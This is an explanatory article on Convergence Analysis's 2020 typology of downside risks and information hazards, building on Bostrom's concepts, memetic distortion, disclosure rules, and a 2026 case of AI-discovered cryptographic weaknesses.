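# Convergence Analysis's typology of downside risks and information hazards

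## The post, its authors and the idea of an information hazard

*Mapping downside risks and information hazards* is a short essay that Michael Aird published on the discussion site LessWrong on 20 February 2020. It is about the harm that well-meant actions can do, which is sometimes larger than the good. For example, research on defence against pandemics may turn up facts that would help an attacker, and a new charitable project may draw money and attention away from better ones. Aird uses the term "downside risk" for the possibility, before the event, that something will have a bad effect even though it is good overall, or is meant or expected to be.

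The essay consists mostly of diagrams with explanations. The diagrams sort effects by whether they are good or bad and whether anyone intended them, and show where harm from true information fits. Aird did not present the ideas as new. He expected most readers to know them already, but thought it would still help to show how they fit together.

Aird wrote the post for Convergence Analysis, a small research group, and thanked its two founders, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, for helping to develop the ideas. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) write in *Announcing Convergence Analysis* that the group was a research collaboration between the founders and a changing set of other people from 2017 to 2021. They studied strategy for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The 2020 posts come from that period.

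Convergence Analysis is a rather different organisation today. Kristoffersson and Cheng relaunched it in March 2024 as an AI think tank with a team of ten. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* gives a budget of $950,000 for that year and lists reports on AI scenarios, regulation and economics, but nothing on information hazards. When the review came out in March 2025, the group had nine staff and enough money to last until June. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes the group as a US nonprofit that does its own research on AI safety and governance and hosts outside teams. The group charges about 7% of what a team spends to hold the team's grants, pay its people and file its paperwork.

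The map is on LessWrong but not on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. This is a little surprising, since they were an obvious audience. Convergence Analysis had put its introductory post on both sites, but Aird said in an EA Forum comment that most of the group's posts on the topic would go on LessWrong as a "sequence", a linked series. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* page accordingly lists the introduction but not the map.

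### Bostrom's concept

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom observed that almost everyone favours knowledge in general but makes exceptions. Courts keep some things from jurors, firms guard trade secrets, and doctors running a trial do not tell patients who got the placebo. He wanted a vocabulary for the ways knowledge can cause harm. He did not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, and he said that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to do both.

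Bostrom limited the term "information hazard" to true information because false information obviously does harm, for instance when people take a carcinogenic drug they were told was safe. He also left out commands. A dictator who orders an invasion spreads information that leads to a great deal of harm, but the harm comes from giving the order. The restriction to true information matters for the Convergence posts because a true idea can become false as people retell it, and Bostrom's term does not cover the false version.

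Bostrom begins with the ways in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and once somebody has built a bomb, everyone else learns that it can be done. An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to dangerous ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones. If defenders focus their public discussion on viruses and say little about explosives or chemicals, they have done part of that search for the attacker.

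So "it's already on the internet" is a weaker defence than it sounds. But trying to hide an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

This part of the typology ends with three more modes. In a template hazard, people may imitate a bad role model. In a signaling hazard, an action may reveal something about the person who takes it, as when serious academics avoid a subject because it attracts cranks. In an evocation hazard, a vivid description may stir up undesirable states of mind that a dry one would not.

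Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do, into six broad groups. These include adversarial risks, such as a burglar learning when the owners will be home, and risks to valuable states and activities, such as a spoiler that ruins a film. The same hazard can be classified by both mode and harm. A pathogen's genome in a terrorist's hands is a data hazard because of the form in which the information travels, and an "enemy hazard" because of the harm it does.

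Aird's map sorts hazards by what the people who produced or shared the information intended, and Bostrom does not. Bostrom does consider the intent of whoever obtains the information. He gives one name to the hazard from an enemy who learns our secrets and means to hurt us, and another to the hazard from a rival job applicant who knows more and may hurt us without meaning to. Suppose one group of scientists draws up a bomb blueprint for its own army to use, and another group publishes the same blueprint without thinking about who will read it. Bostrom would call both cases data hazards, while Aird would put the resulting deaths in different parts of the map.

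Bostrom also touches on the question of who is judging, which became central for Aird. If the police find out where a criminal is hiding, the information enables them to harm the criminal, and rightly so. Bostrom would not class that possibility as a risk, but he adds that it is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. Aird formalizes this in his map by separating the role of the person who acts from that of the person who judges the effects.

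### Aird's clarifications

By 2020 Aird had noticed that people often used the term "information hazard" without defining it, that many of them had not read Bostrom's 34-page paper, and that some misunderstood the term. He wrote Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* to address this. The post contains no new ideas of his own, as he says, but it makes some distinctions more sharply than Bostrom did, and readers questioned several of them in the comments.

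An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever occurs. Someone who writes a paper on a technology that looks dangerous can create an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. One LessWrong reader thought this was confused, and that the distinction worth making was between something being a hazard and our knowing that it is one. Aird replied that the concept is most useful beforehand, when somebody must decide whether to share a finding based only on what they know. We talk the same way about the risks of dying in a car crash and in a plane crash, though most of us will die in neither. The reader then compared it to a gun with a bullet in one chamber out of *n*. The risk of firing it once is 1/*n*, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Aird agreed that this was what he meant.

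Treating risk as dependent on what people know seems right for someone who has a decision to make. The drawback is that two people with different evidence can disagree about whether a paper is hazardous, even if both reason well.

The term "information hazard" could also become vacuous, since almost any discovery might conceivably hurt somebody. A reader on the EA Forum had wondered whether all basic research would count. Aird answered with a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for true information that might prove risky, though no one has identified a specific way it could do harm. He credited Kristoffersson with pushing him to think about the issue. Most of biology would get at most this label, and Aird thought it unhelpful to call the whole field an information hazard.

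Probability alone cannot separate the two labels, because a suspicion that there might be a risk already amounts to a small risk. The distinction depends on whether anyone can describe how the information could lead to harm. This is workable, but a finding can move from one label to the other simply because somebody has examined it more closely. The EA Forum reader suggested a finer measure based on how far a piece of research is from any concrete risk.

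Aird also corrected the common use of "information hazard" to mean only information that harms whoever learns it, such as spoilers or, for some people, the date of their own death. In the cases that worry people most, such as instructions for a nuclear or biological weapon, the victims are mainly people who never had the information. Aird found no settled name for the narrower category and favoured "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard". The narrower usage persisted, and people continued to argue about the word "infohazard".

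Aird explained only in the comments that he takes an information hazard to be a risk of some notable harm, even if the information would not make the world worse overall. A finding can therefore be hazardous and still worth publishing. He was unsure whether this matched standard usage, and said that, from memory, Bostrom had not made the point explicitly. Bostrom's example of the police comes close but does not settle it. Bostrom excludes harm that is itself justified, such as the arrest of a criminal, while Aird counts harm that is bad in itself even when larger benefits outweigh it, such as the misuse of a medical discovery that saves many more people than it kills. The positions are compatible, though in some cases it will be hard to tell whether a harm is justified or only outweighed.

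The same LessWrong reader asked about ideas that are dangerous only in combination. Aird gave the example of nuclear physics, where some early research would probably have been almost purely beneficial if certain other discoveries had not followed. He preferred to call the early research itself an information hazard, because it made the later, harmful steps more likely, rather than call each piece safe and only the combination risky. This is consistent with treating hazards as risks before the event, but it leaves researchers with the difficult task of guessing what other people will discover.

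### The rest of the sequence

Convergence collected five posts on LessWrong under the title *Information hazards and downside risks*:

- *What are information hazards?* (18 February 2020, and on the EA Forum from 5 February) explains Bostrom's concept and the misreadings of it.
- *Mapping downside risks and information hazards* (20 February) contains the map.
- *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* (23 February) is about when to worry over a piece of information, and how to respond.
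- *Memetic downside risks: How ideas can evolve and cause harm* (25 February) is about unintended harm from the way ideas change as people pass them on.
- *Good and bad ways to think about downside risks* (11 June) compares attitudes people take to the possible harms of their own actions.

The posts of 23 and 25 February grew out of *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, an earlier essay by Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson on the blog Qualia Computing. Their term "memetic hazard" is broader than Bostrom's "information hazard" because it covers false claims and mistaken beliefs as well as true information.

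Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson also argue that work that looks plainly good may do harm on balance, with AI as the example. Suppose it is 100 times harder to build an AI that shares human aims than one that does not. Research meant for the safe kind will usually help the unsafe kind a little too, and if it helps the unsafe kind by more than a hundredth as much, it does more harm than good. To use made-up numbers, say the safe system needs 100 units of progress and the unsafe one needs a single unit. A project that contributes one unit to the safe system covers 1% of the distance. If 0.02 units spill over to the unsafe system, that covers 2% of its distance, so the project has brought the unsafe system proportionally closer to completion. The argument depends entirely on how much harder the safe system is to build and how much of the research spills over, and they offer the figure of 100 only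 as a supposition.

Convergence recommends using expected value to judge whether an action is worth its risks. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that publishing a result has a 95% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 5% chance of a harm worth 300. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5.5, so the result should stay unpublished even though publication would very probably go well.

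Such estimates are often wrong, and the errors matter more when many people hold the same information. If each of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful actions happen too often. This is the unilateralist's curse, another subject of Bostrom's work. If ten laboratories have each made the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single publication is enough to release the information, and nobody can take it back. A laboratory that suspects others are withholding the same result therefore has a reason to lower its own estimate of the benefits before it acts.

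## How the map sorts the effects of an action

Aird draws a square and divides it into four boxes with two lines. The vertical line separates positive effects, on the left, from negative ones, on the right. The horizontal line separates effects the actor intended, at the top, from unintended ones, at the bottom. Every effect of an action is supposed to fall into one of the four boxes.

### Two axes and two points of view

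Whether an effect is positive or negative depends on the values of the analyst, the person using the map to think about an action. Whether it is intended depends on the actor, the person who performs or might perform the action. Someone deciding whether to become a diplomat is both analyst and actor. If she thinks wars between great powers are bad, making them less likely is a positive effect of the career, and it is intended if it is her reason for joining.

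In terrorism, the person who judges the effects is usually not the person who acts. An outside observer counts the deaths from a bombing as negative, although the bombers regard them as a success. The deaths still count as intended because the bombers meant to kill. If Aird had used one person's viewpoint for both axes, the box for intended negative effects would be nearly empty, since people seldom aim at things they think are bad.

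| | Positive, in the analyst's view | Negative, in the analyst's view |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended by the actor** | A diplomat makes a war between great powers less likely | A terrorist attack kills people |
| **Not intended by the actor** | A research project turns up a useful result that nobody was looking for | A surveillance system meant to prevent catastrophes leads to totalitarian rule |

Older schemes had trouble specifying whose values to use. In 1949, the sociologist Robert Merton sorted unintended consequences by whether they were functional, dysfunctional or irrelevant for a given social system. The encyclopedia entry *Unintended or unanticipated consequences* objects that one then has to ask "Dysfunctional for whom?" Aird lets the person using the map decide. This is clear, but it means an action has no single map. Two analysts who disagree about whether economic growth is good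 will put the same effect in opposite columns, and the scheme gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

Aird uses "intend" in a loose, everyday sense and quotes a dictionary definition, "to have as a plan or purpose". Any effect the actor didn't anticipate was therefore unintended, since people can't aim for something that hasn't occurred to them. But an unintended effect may still have been anticipated, because people sometimes foresee an effect without wanting it.

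The boxes are all the same size, but this has no meaning. Aird suspects that unintended harm is much more common than intended harm.

### Downside risks and downside effects

"Downside risk" refers to harm that might happen, and Aird also wanted a term for harm that had already happened. "Downside effect" seemed the natural choice, though he found surprisingly few people using it. He used it to mean, roughly, any bad result of something that does good on the whole, or that somebody intended or expected to do good. He places downside effects in the bottom right box, with the unintended negative effects.

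Someone who has not yet acted needs a map of possible effects rather than actual ones. In that version, the bottom right box holds downside risks. Convergence Analysis published a diagram of this kind five days later, in its post on memetic downside risks. The post adds that a downside risk lowers an action's expected value but need not make it negative, because the possible benefits may be larger. Nearly every worthwhile project has some downside risk, so finding one is not by itself a reason to give the project up.

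A downside effect is therefore different from harm in the sense used in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. There, an action does harm if it leaves the world worse than it would have been without the action. Harm in this sense depends on all the action's results taken together, while a downside effect is only one of them. A vaccination campaign that saves thousands of people and gives a few a severe allergic reaction has downside effects but does no harm in this sense.

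The guide also states its baseline explicitly, which Aird's map does not. The baseline matters for one of his own examples, the project that draws money away from better ones, because the effect is negative only compared with where the money would otherwise have gone.

### Where information hazards fall

Aird next draws an irregular blob across the middle of the square, reaching into all four boxes. The blob contains the effects of sharing true information, with benefits in its left half and harms in its right. An information hazard is the risk of such a harm, so strictly it belongs on the version of the map that shows possibilities. Aird made the same distinction in the comments on Convergence Analysis's earlier post, using a pandemic as the example. A pandemic is a harm that could follow from spreading certain information, which makes the information hazardous, but the pandemic itself is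 not an information hazard.

Examples are easy to find for three parts of the blob. People pay for education, research and journalism largely because they expect benefits from information. Research aimed at one question often produces useful discoveries about another, which are unintended benefits. Scientists who publish the genome of a lethal pathogen to help vaccine developers may also help an attacker. The risk of that unintended harm is both an information hazard and a downside risk.

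An information hazard can also involve intended harm, as when scientists draw up a bomb blueprint for their own army to use. An analyst who thinks such use would be bad puts the resulting deaths in the top right box. The blueprint creates an information hazard but not a downside risk, because the scientists wanted this outcome. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard allows for such cases because it doesn't depend on what the person sharing the information wanted. Some downside risks have nothing to do with information, such as the risk of diverting money from a better project.

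An analyst also has to decide whose action to map. If an attacker uses the published genome to kill people, the deaths are an intended effect of the attack but an unintended effect of the publication. Two people who discuss the deaths without saying which action they mean may wrongly think they disagree.

The same information can also have effects in several boxes, depending on who receives it. Aird pointed out in the same comments that most current information hazards would disappear if nobody were malicious or careless. So the scientists who publish the genome have to judge what its likely readers will do with it.

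### The computer science student

Aird's main worked example is a computer science student who is thinking of becoming an AI safety researcher focused on preventing catastrophes. The student is both the actor and the analyst.

Two of the effects are the student's reasons for choosing the career. The research might bring progress towards AI that is safe and shares human aims. This is an intended positive effect, and it lies inside the blob because it comes from sharing true information. The student might also earn a good salary and donate some of it to reducing other risks, such as engineered diseases. This effect is also intended and positive, but it lies outside the blob.

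The student might also have many interesting conversations. These would be enjoyable, but the student did not specifically anticipate them or choose the career for them, so they are an unintended positive effect.

The last possibility is that insights meant for safety make AI more capable in general. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, describes two ways this could happen. First, a safer system is less likely to do things its owners do not want, which makes it more capable from their point of view. Second, some safety researchers try to make systems learn human preferences from examples. Such a system may need a very good model of human psychology, and building that model could require substantial advances in AI capabilities.

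Aird splits the effects of faster progress in capabilities between two boxes. Better medical diagnosis and treatment, earlier detection of pandemics and cleaner energy are possible unintended positive effects. Faster progress could also bring unsafe AI closer, which is an unintended negative effect and the information hazard in the example. The split seems right, but it shows that the sorting depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the effects. A student who wrote only "faster AI progress" would not know which box to put it in.

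Aird says the student should avoid the career if the hazard is large enough to make it harmful in expectation. Otherwise, thinking about the risk beforehand should help the student choose a version of the work that spreads fewer dangerous insights, and notice if the harm starts to happen.

More recent papers on AI safety suggest another entry for the student's bottom right box. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for aligning AI, or making its aims match those of people, may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse because they give whoever runs a system, including someone malicious, fine-grained control over its behaviour. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns of deliberate misuse of alignment methods.

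Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. The 2026 paper points to the help criminals could get from models without safeguards, the higher stakes as AI acts with less human oversight, and reported suicides that it attributes to missing or faulty alignment.

Misuse is harder to avoid than the harm in Aird's example, which comes from insights that spill over into other work. The student in that example can look for a project with less spillover. But an alignment technique can be misused because it works, so the student would have to look for a different kind of technique. *Misalignment or misuse?* accordingly proposes research on ways to prevent an AI takeover that do not provide such fine-grained control.

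*Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* quotes an argument that casts doubt even on the intended benefit. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that important safety problems remain unsolved. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for problems that are obscure or hard to understand. If so, work on the visible problems may have a low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk. The argument assumes that leaders would wait and that the obscure problems are serious, and the student has to take a view on both before writing "safer AI" in the positive column.

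### Foreseen harm and the word "unintended"

In Aird's surveillance example, an actor introduces mass surveillance to reduce existential risk. The actor realises this could lead to totalitarianism, thinks that would be bad, and goes ahead because the benefits seem larger. Aird suggests that the totalitarianism was anticipated but not intended. He admits that this becomes debatable if the actor was certain the bad effect would happen, or if the good effect could not happen without it, and he sets such cases aside.

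Philosophers have long argued about these cases. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Only the first intends the deaths, so on Aird's map the deaths would go in the top right box for the first bomber and the bottom right for the second, even if both were certain that civilians would die.

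This deals with certainty, but it is often hard to tell a means from a side effect. If surveillance prevents disasters only because the state can watch everyone all the time, one could call the loss of privacy the means of preventing them, or a side effect so close to the means that the difference hardly matters. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged.

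The two axes may also be less independent than they look. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone steers a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. We tend to call the death a side effect if the aim was to save five other workers, but we are more inclined to call it intended if the aim was to spare a rare wildflower. Intention on the map is meant to be a fact about the actor, but an analyst has to place the effect. An analyst who strongly disapproves of a harm may move it from the bottom row to the top without learning anything new about what the actor wanted.

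The bottom right box mixes harms that the actor foresaw and accepted with harms that the actor never thought of, which is probably a bigger drawback in practice. An actor who has foreseen a harm can weigh it and try to reduce it, but one who hasn't needs more research, or a critic, to notice it. The EA Forum wiki's entry *Accidental harm* covers only harm from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good. The totalitarianism in Aird's example is a downside effect, but it would not be accidental harm in this sense.

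The difference matters most when people map their own future actions, as the student does. They can only write down effects they have thought of, so every harm on the map is foreseen. Foreseen but unwanted harm is therefore the normal case for a person planning a project, though it may look like a special case in Aird's discussion. Benefits can even move to a different box. Once the student thinks of better medical diagnosis and starts to count it as a reason for the career, it is no longer clearly unintended.

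### Whose good the definition uses

Aird concedes in a footnote that the definition of a downside effect does not quite match the bottom right box. Suppose terrorists carry out a small attack that hurts some people but also gives the authorities information that leads to the capture of several groups. If the world is better off on balance, the injuries are a negative effect of something good overall, so they fit the definition even though the terrorists intended them. Aird thinks such convoluted cases can mostly be ignored.

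Aird does not discuss the opposite mismatch, which seems more common. If a burglar knocks over a candle and burns the house down, the fire is negative and unintended, so it belongs in the bottom right box. But it is not a downside effect by Aird's definition, because the burglary was not good overall and nobody meant it to be, at least in any sense the analyst would accept.

The definition works better if "good" always means good by the analyst's values, although the burglar's fire then has no name. If the actor's own idea of good were enough, the burglary would count as "intended to be good" because the burglar expected it to be good for himself. But so would an attack by terrorists who believe in their cause, and the deaths they wanted would become downside effects. Aird's rare exception would then be common.

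Convergence Analysis' later post defines a downside risk more simply, as essentially a risk that an action will have an unintended negative effect. This matches the box exactly. The fire counts as a downside risk under this definition but the terrorists' injuries do not, though an action no longer needs an upside to have a downside. Aird was writing mainly for people with well-meant projects, and for them the two definitions will nearly always give the same result.

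### Size, probability and the ways work goes wrong

The map leaves out neutral effects, whereas Merton had a class for irrelevant consequences. Aird counts an effect as neutral if it is tiny or if its good and bad aspects roughly cancel out. Omitting tiny effects does little harm, but omitting one with large good and bad aspects matters more, because a small change in circumstances could make it good or bad overall. The analyst can sometimes place such an effect on the map by splitting it, as Aird does with faster AI progress.

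Aird chose simple categories, so an effect's position within its box doesn't show how large it is, and nothing on the map shows how probable it is. He mentions that one could instead use a continuous scale, with very good effects far to the left, neutral ones on the vertical line, and effects of debatable intention near the horizontal line.

For this reason, the map is not enough to decide whether to act. Suppose the student sees a 10% chance of a safety advance worth 100 units and a 5% chance of a spillover that does 100 units of damage. The expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 5. If the damage were 400 units, the expected value would be −10, but the map would look the same. Aird says in a footnote that he wants to help people consider the range of effects their actions could have, and is not making claims about which actions they should take.

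The map also classifies effects, not the ways in which work backfires. Aird mentions three of these ways in his opening paragraph: information hazards, ideas that become distorted, and resources diverted from something better. Only information hazards get their own area on the map. Someone who wants to know what could go wrong with a project learns that the answers belong in the bottom right box, but gets little help finding them.

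Aird left the subtypes of downside risk to future work and suggested someone might also map Bostrom's types of information hazard. His other ideas included a third dimension for the map, diagrams that separate direct from indirect or short-term from long-term effects, and decision trees. A decision tree has branches for chance events, so it could include the probabilities that the map lacks.

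## The companion posts: distorted ideas and rules for deciding what to share

Convergence Analysis's post on memetic downside risks covers the distorted ideas that have no area of their own on Aird's map. A memetic downside risk is a risk of unintended harm from the way an idea changes as people copy it and pass it on.

The name comes from "meme", a unit of culture that spreads from person to person, and Convergence Analysis explains the process by analogy with biological evolution. People replicate an idea by repeating it, and they introduce mutations when they get parts wrong or leave parts out. Selection happens because some versions spread better than others. "Idea" here covers almost anything people can pass on, including false claims, value judgements, plans and methods, and a new wording counts as a new version.

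### Four directions of change

Convergence expects selection to favour versions of an idea that are simple, salient, useful or seem useful. Simple versions are easier to remember and explain, and frightening versions are especially likely to stand out. Suppose an AI researcher urges careful thought about existential risks from AI and suggests ways to reduce them. Several newspapers cover this, and the article that spreads furthest has a picture of the Terminator, a headline about extinction within 20 years, and none of the researcher's suggestions. People may end up respecting AI safety work less than before.

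A drift towards usefulness is normally good. Scientists keep improving methods such as microscopy, and better versions replace older ones. But better methods also speed up work on dangerous technologies. An idea can also be useful for social reasons. If people repeat political claims partly to show loyalty to their group, extreme claims may displace accurate ones.

Ideas can also spread because they seem useful, even if they aren't. A scientist might report that a cancer treatment looks promising, based on an exploratory study with an unrepresentative sample. The claim that the treatment definitely works seems more useful to journalists and patients, so they repeat that instead, and money goes to the alleged cure rather than better candidates. This is less likely when people can easily check whether an idea works.

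Some changes to an idea are random, as in the game of telephone, where each player mishears the last. Convergence expects most of these changes to be small, and most to make the idea worse, because there are more ways to spoil an idea than to improve it.

One commenter on the post suggested another example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The commenter had criticised Maslow for ignoring people who pursue higher needs before meeting all their lower ones. But Maslow's original paper turned out to discuss such people and to describe the theory as somewhat speculative, and the popular version had left out both points.

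The four directions overlap a good deal. The frightening headline is also simpler than what the researcher said, and the miracle cure is more striking than the exploratory study. With so many directions, one can explain the success of almost any idea after the fact, so the list is more useful as a reminder of what to watch for than as a way to predict which version will spread most. Convergence concedes that many of its claims are "somewhat speculative" and asks for evidence on how often ideas move in each direction and how often this does harm. It also accepts that two common criticisms of memetics, that much of it is common sense and that it lacks empirical support, apply to some extent to its own post.

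### Earning to give

Convergence's main real-world example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate more to good causes. 80,000 Hours popularised the idea, and many people came to think it was the organisation's main advice. This put off some people who would otherwise have been interested. In Convergence's account, the idea was valuable, but people dropped the context when they repeated it, and the media preferred the cruder version because it attracted more attention.

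80,000 Hours puts more of the blame on itself. In July 2015, it published a straw poll of four of its staff on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term (80,000 Hours, 2015). The answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. But in the same post, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, had let journalists focus on it, and had once believed that a large proportion of people should do it. So some of the apparent mutation was an accurate memory of the organisation's earlier message.

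Correcting the misunderstanding then caused a new one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a post meant to play down earning to give "created a much stronger meme than we intended". The EA Forum post *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* gives a plausible reason. People who had never held the misconception, or who heard the correction many times, understood it differently from the people who needed it.

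By 2020, 80,000 Hours had a similar problem with AI. It informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists, who thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did. Because people might overcorrect, it decided against the obvious remedy of a post announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI. Instead, it gave other careers more prominence and used its podcast to air doubts about the focus on AI.

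Convergence's advice draws on Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism developed partly in response to the trouble over earning to give. Fidelity is how much of the original message survives as it spreads. Effective altruism consists of many connected ideas with qualifications attached, and some ways of spreading them lose the connections and qualifications. The Centre therefore became more cautious about mass media and arguments on Twitter, and put more effort into academic publications and meetings in person. These reach fewer people, and Convergence notes that some people may already be too cautious.

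### Overlap with information hazards, and a dispute over the name

Some memetic downside risks are not information hazards, because an information hazard requires true information. For example, false claims in alternative medicine may spread because they are simpler and sound more impressive than those of mainstream medicine, and people who believe them may go without effective treatment. This risk is memetic because the harm comes from how the ideas evolved.

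Some information hazards involve no change in an idea. If a scientist gives a pathogen's genome to someone who will use it as a weapon, the danger exists even if the sequence is accurate and the recipient never passes it on. The improved research methods belong to both classes when they consist of true information, because they become more dangerous as people refine them.

Convergence had meant to call its new class "memetic hazards" or "meme hazards", following the earlier essay by Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson. Will Bradshaw objected in a LessWrong discussion that included Aird. He argued that "memetic hazard" already meant information that harms whoever learns it, a usage he thought came from SCP, an online fiction project. Convergence's choice would create two nearly identical terms, one for roughly a subset of information hazards and the other for something wider. He compared this to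 the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, which are three different bodies.

Bradshaw also doubted that the wider class needed a name, since everyone knows that falsehoods do harm. Aird replied that he wanted to draw attention to how ideas mutate and how catchier versions spread, and that "communication hazard", one of Bradshaw's suggestions, did not seem to capture this. But he accepted that the older usage was more established than he had thought. The published post uses "memetic downside risk" and thanks Bradshaw for comments on a draft. The new term is clumsier but unlikely to be confused with the old one.

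### A rule for deciding what to share

*Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* is mainly for people who research, or often think about, advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. Worrying about every piece of information would be paralysing, so the post offers a quick way to pick out those that deserve careful thought. As a procedure, it comes to three questions:

1. Does the information concern an advanced technology or a catastrophic risk? If not, it is normally fine to share it without further thought.
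2. Is it potent? Potency is how large an effect the information could have, given how many people it affects, how strongly and for how long. If potency is low, it is again normally fine to share.
3. Is it counterfactually rare? Information is rare in this sense if few other people already have it or would soon get it anyway. If it is both potent and rare, the person should stop and think before sharing it or developing it further.

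Suppose a biologist works out how to engineer a more dangerous virus. The finding is potent and, if nobody else is close to it, rare, so the biologist can make a real difference through an information-related response, which limits or shapes how information is developed or spread. The basic principles of a nuclear weapon are just as potent, but so many people know them that one more person's silence achieves little. In that case, an implementation-related response is more promising. It makes known information harder to use for harm, as controls on uranium do.

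It may be best to share even potent and rare information openly, because the benefits may be larger than the risk. Otherwise the biologist could choose the wording and audience carefully, publish only the safer parts, keep the finding secret or stop the research. The rule only identifies when this choice deserves some time, and the biologist still has to estimate expected value to make it.

The rule is quick to use, but it may understate the risk of sharing obscure public information. A method in an old journal is not rare if anyone can look it up, yet a popular article about it could bring it to an attacker's notice, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Counting the people who know that the information matters would be better than counting those who could find it.

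At about the same time, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked on a closely related problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent the misuse, leaving aside benefits such as economic growth. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for a would-be attacker getting the knowledge even without publication. Information has low counterfactual rarity when this is likely.

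An attacker might discover the knowledge independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in another team's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the last possibility when deciding whether to publish. If every team expects another to publish soon, they all publish, and each can say its own paper made no difference. They argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Convergence's definition of rarity has no such exception, so two laboratories with the same dangerous result could each call it common because the other has it.

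Shevlane and Dafoe also write that a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what a team releases. Working code helps less skilled attackers, while a deep scientific insight helps more skilled ones.

How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, which is a good reason to disclose the flaw once the repair is ready. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was for each building to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant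 fraction of cases, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers.

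The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. And they began strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

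Convergence's first two questions are easy to answer here. The findings concern advanced technology, and a weakness in widely used cryptography could affect a great many people. The effect could also last, because an attacker who has stored encrypted messages may be able to read them years later. It is harder to tell how potent the findings are. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or disclosed whether the weaknesses break them completely.

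The difficult question is how rare the findings are. Two laboratories made theirs separately, which suggests that others will follow. But both have unusually strong unreleased models, so we can infer little about how soon a criminal group could do the same. The findings may be rare today and common in two years, and a yes-or-no question about rarity doesn't capture that change.

The rule favours withholding the findings if they are rare and replacing the vulnerable cryptography if they are not. The companies did both, which seems right because secrecy is useful here mainly for gaining time. Suppose an attacker would independently find a weakness in 12 months. A bank that replaces its cryptography in eight months is safe from new attacks if the secret lasts that long, but a bank that needs three years will be exposed for two of them however well the laboratories keep the secret.

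Shevlane and Dafoe's approach gives a further reason to withhold the methods. A bank can replace its cryptography without knowing how an attack works. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, where the blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The warning itself helps defenders, who could not otherwise have known that replacing their cryptography had become more urgent.

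But attackers also learn from a warning that there is something to find and that AI models can find it. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. Convergence's rule doesn't explain how to distinguish a useful warning from a hint that helps attackers, or whom to tell first. A government can use a weakness for spying as well as for defence, and the statement mentions telling only the American government.

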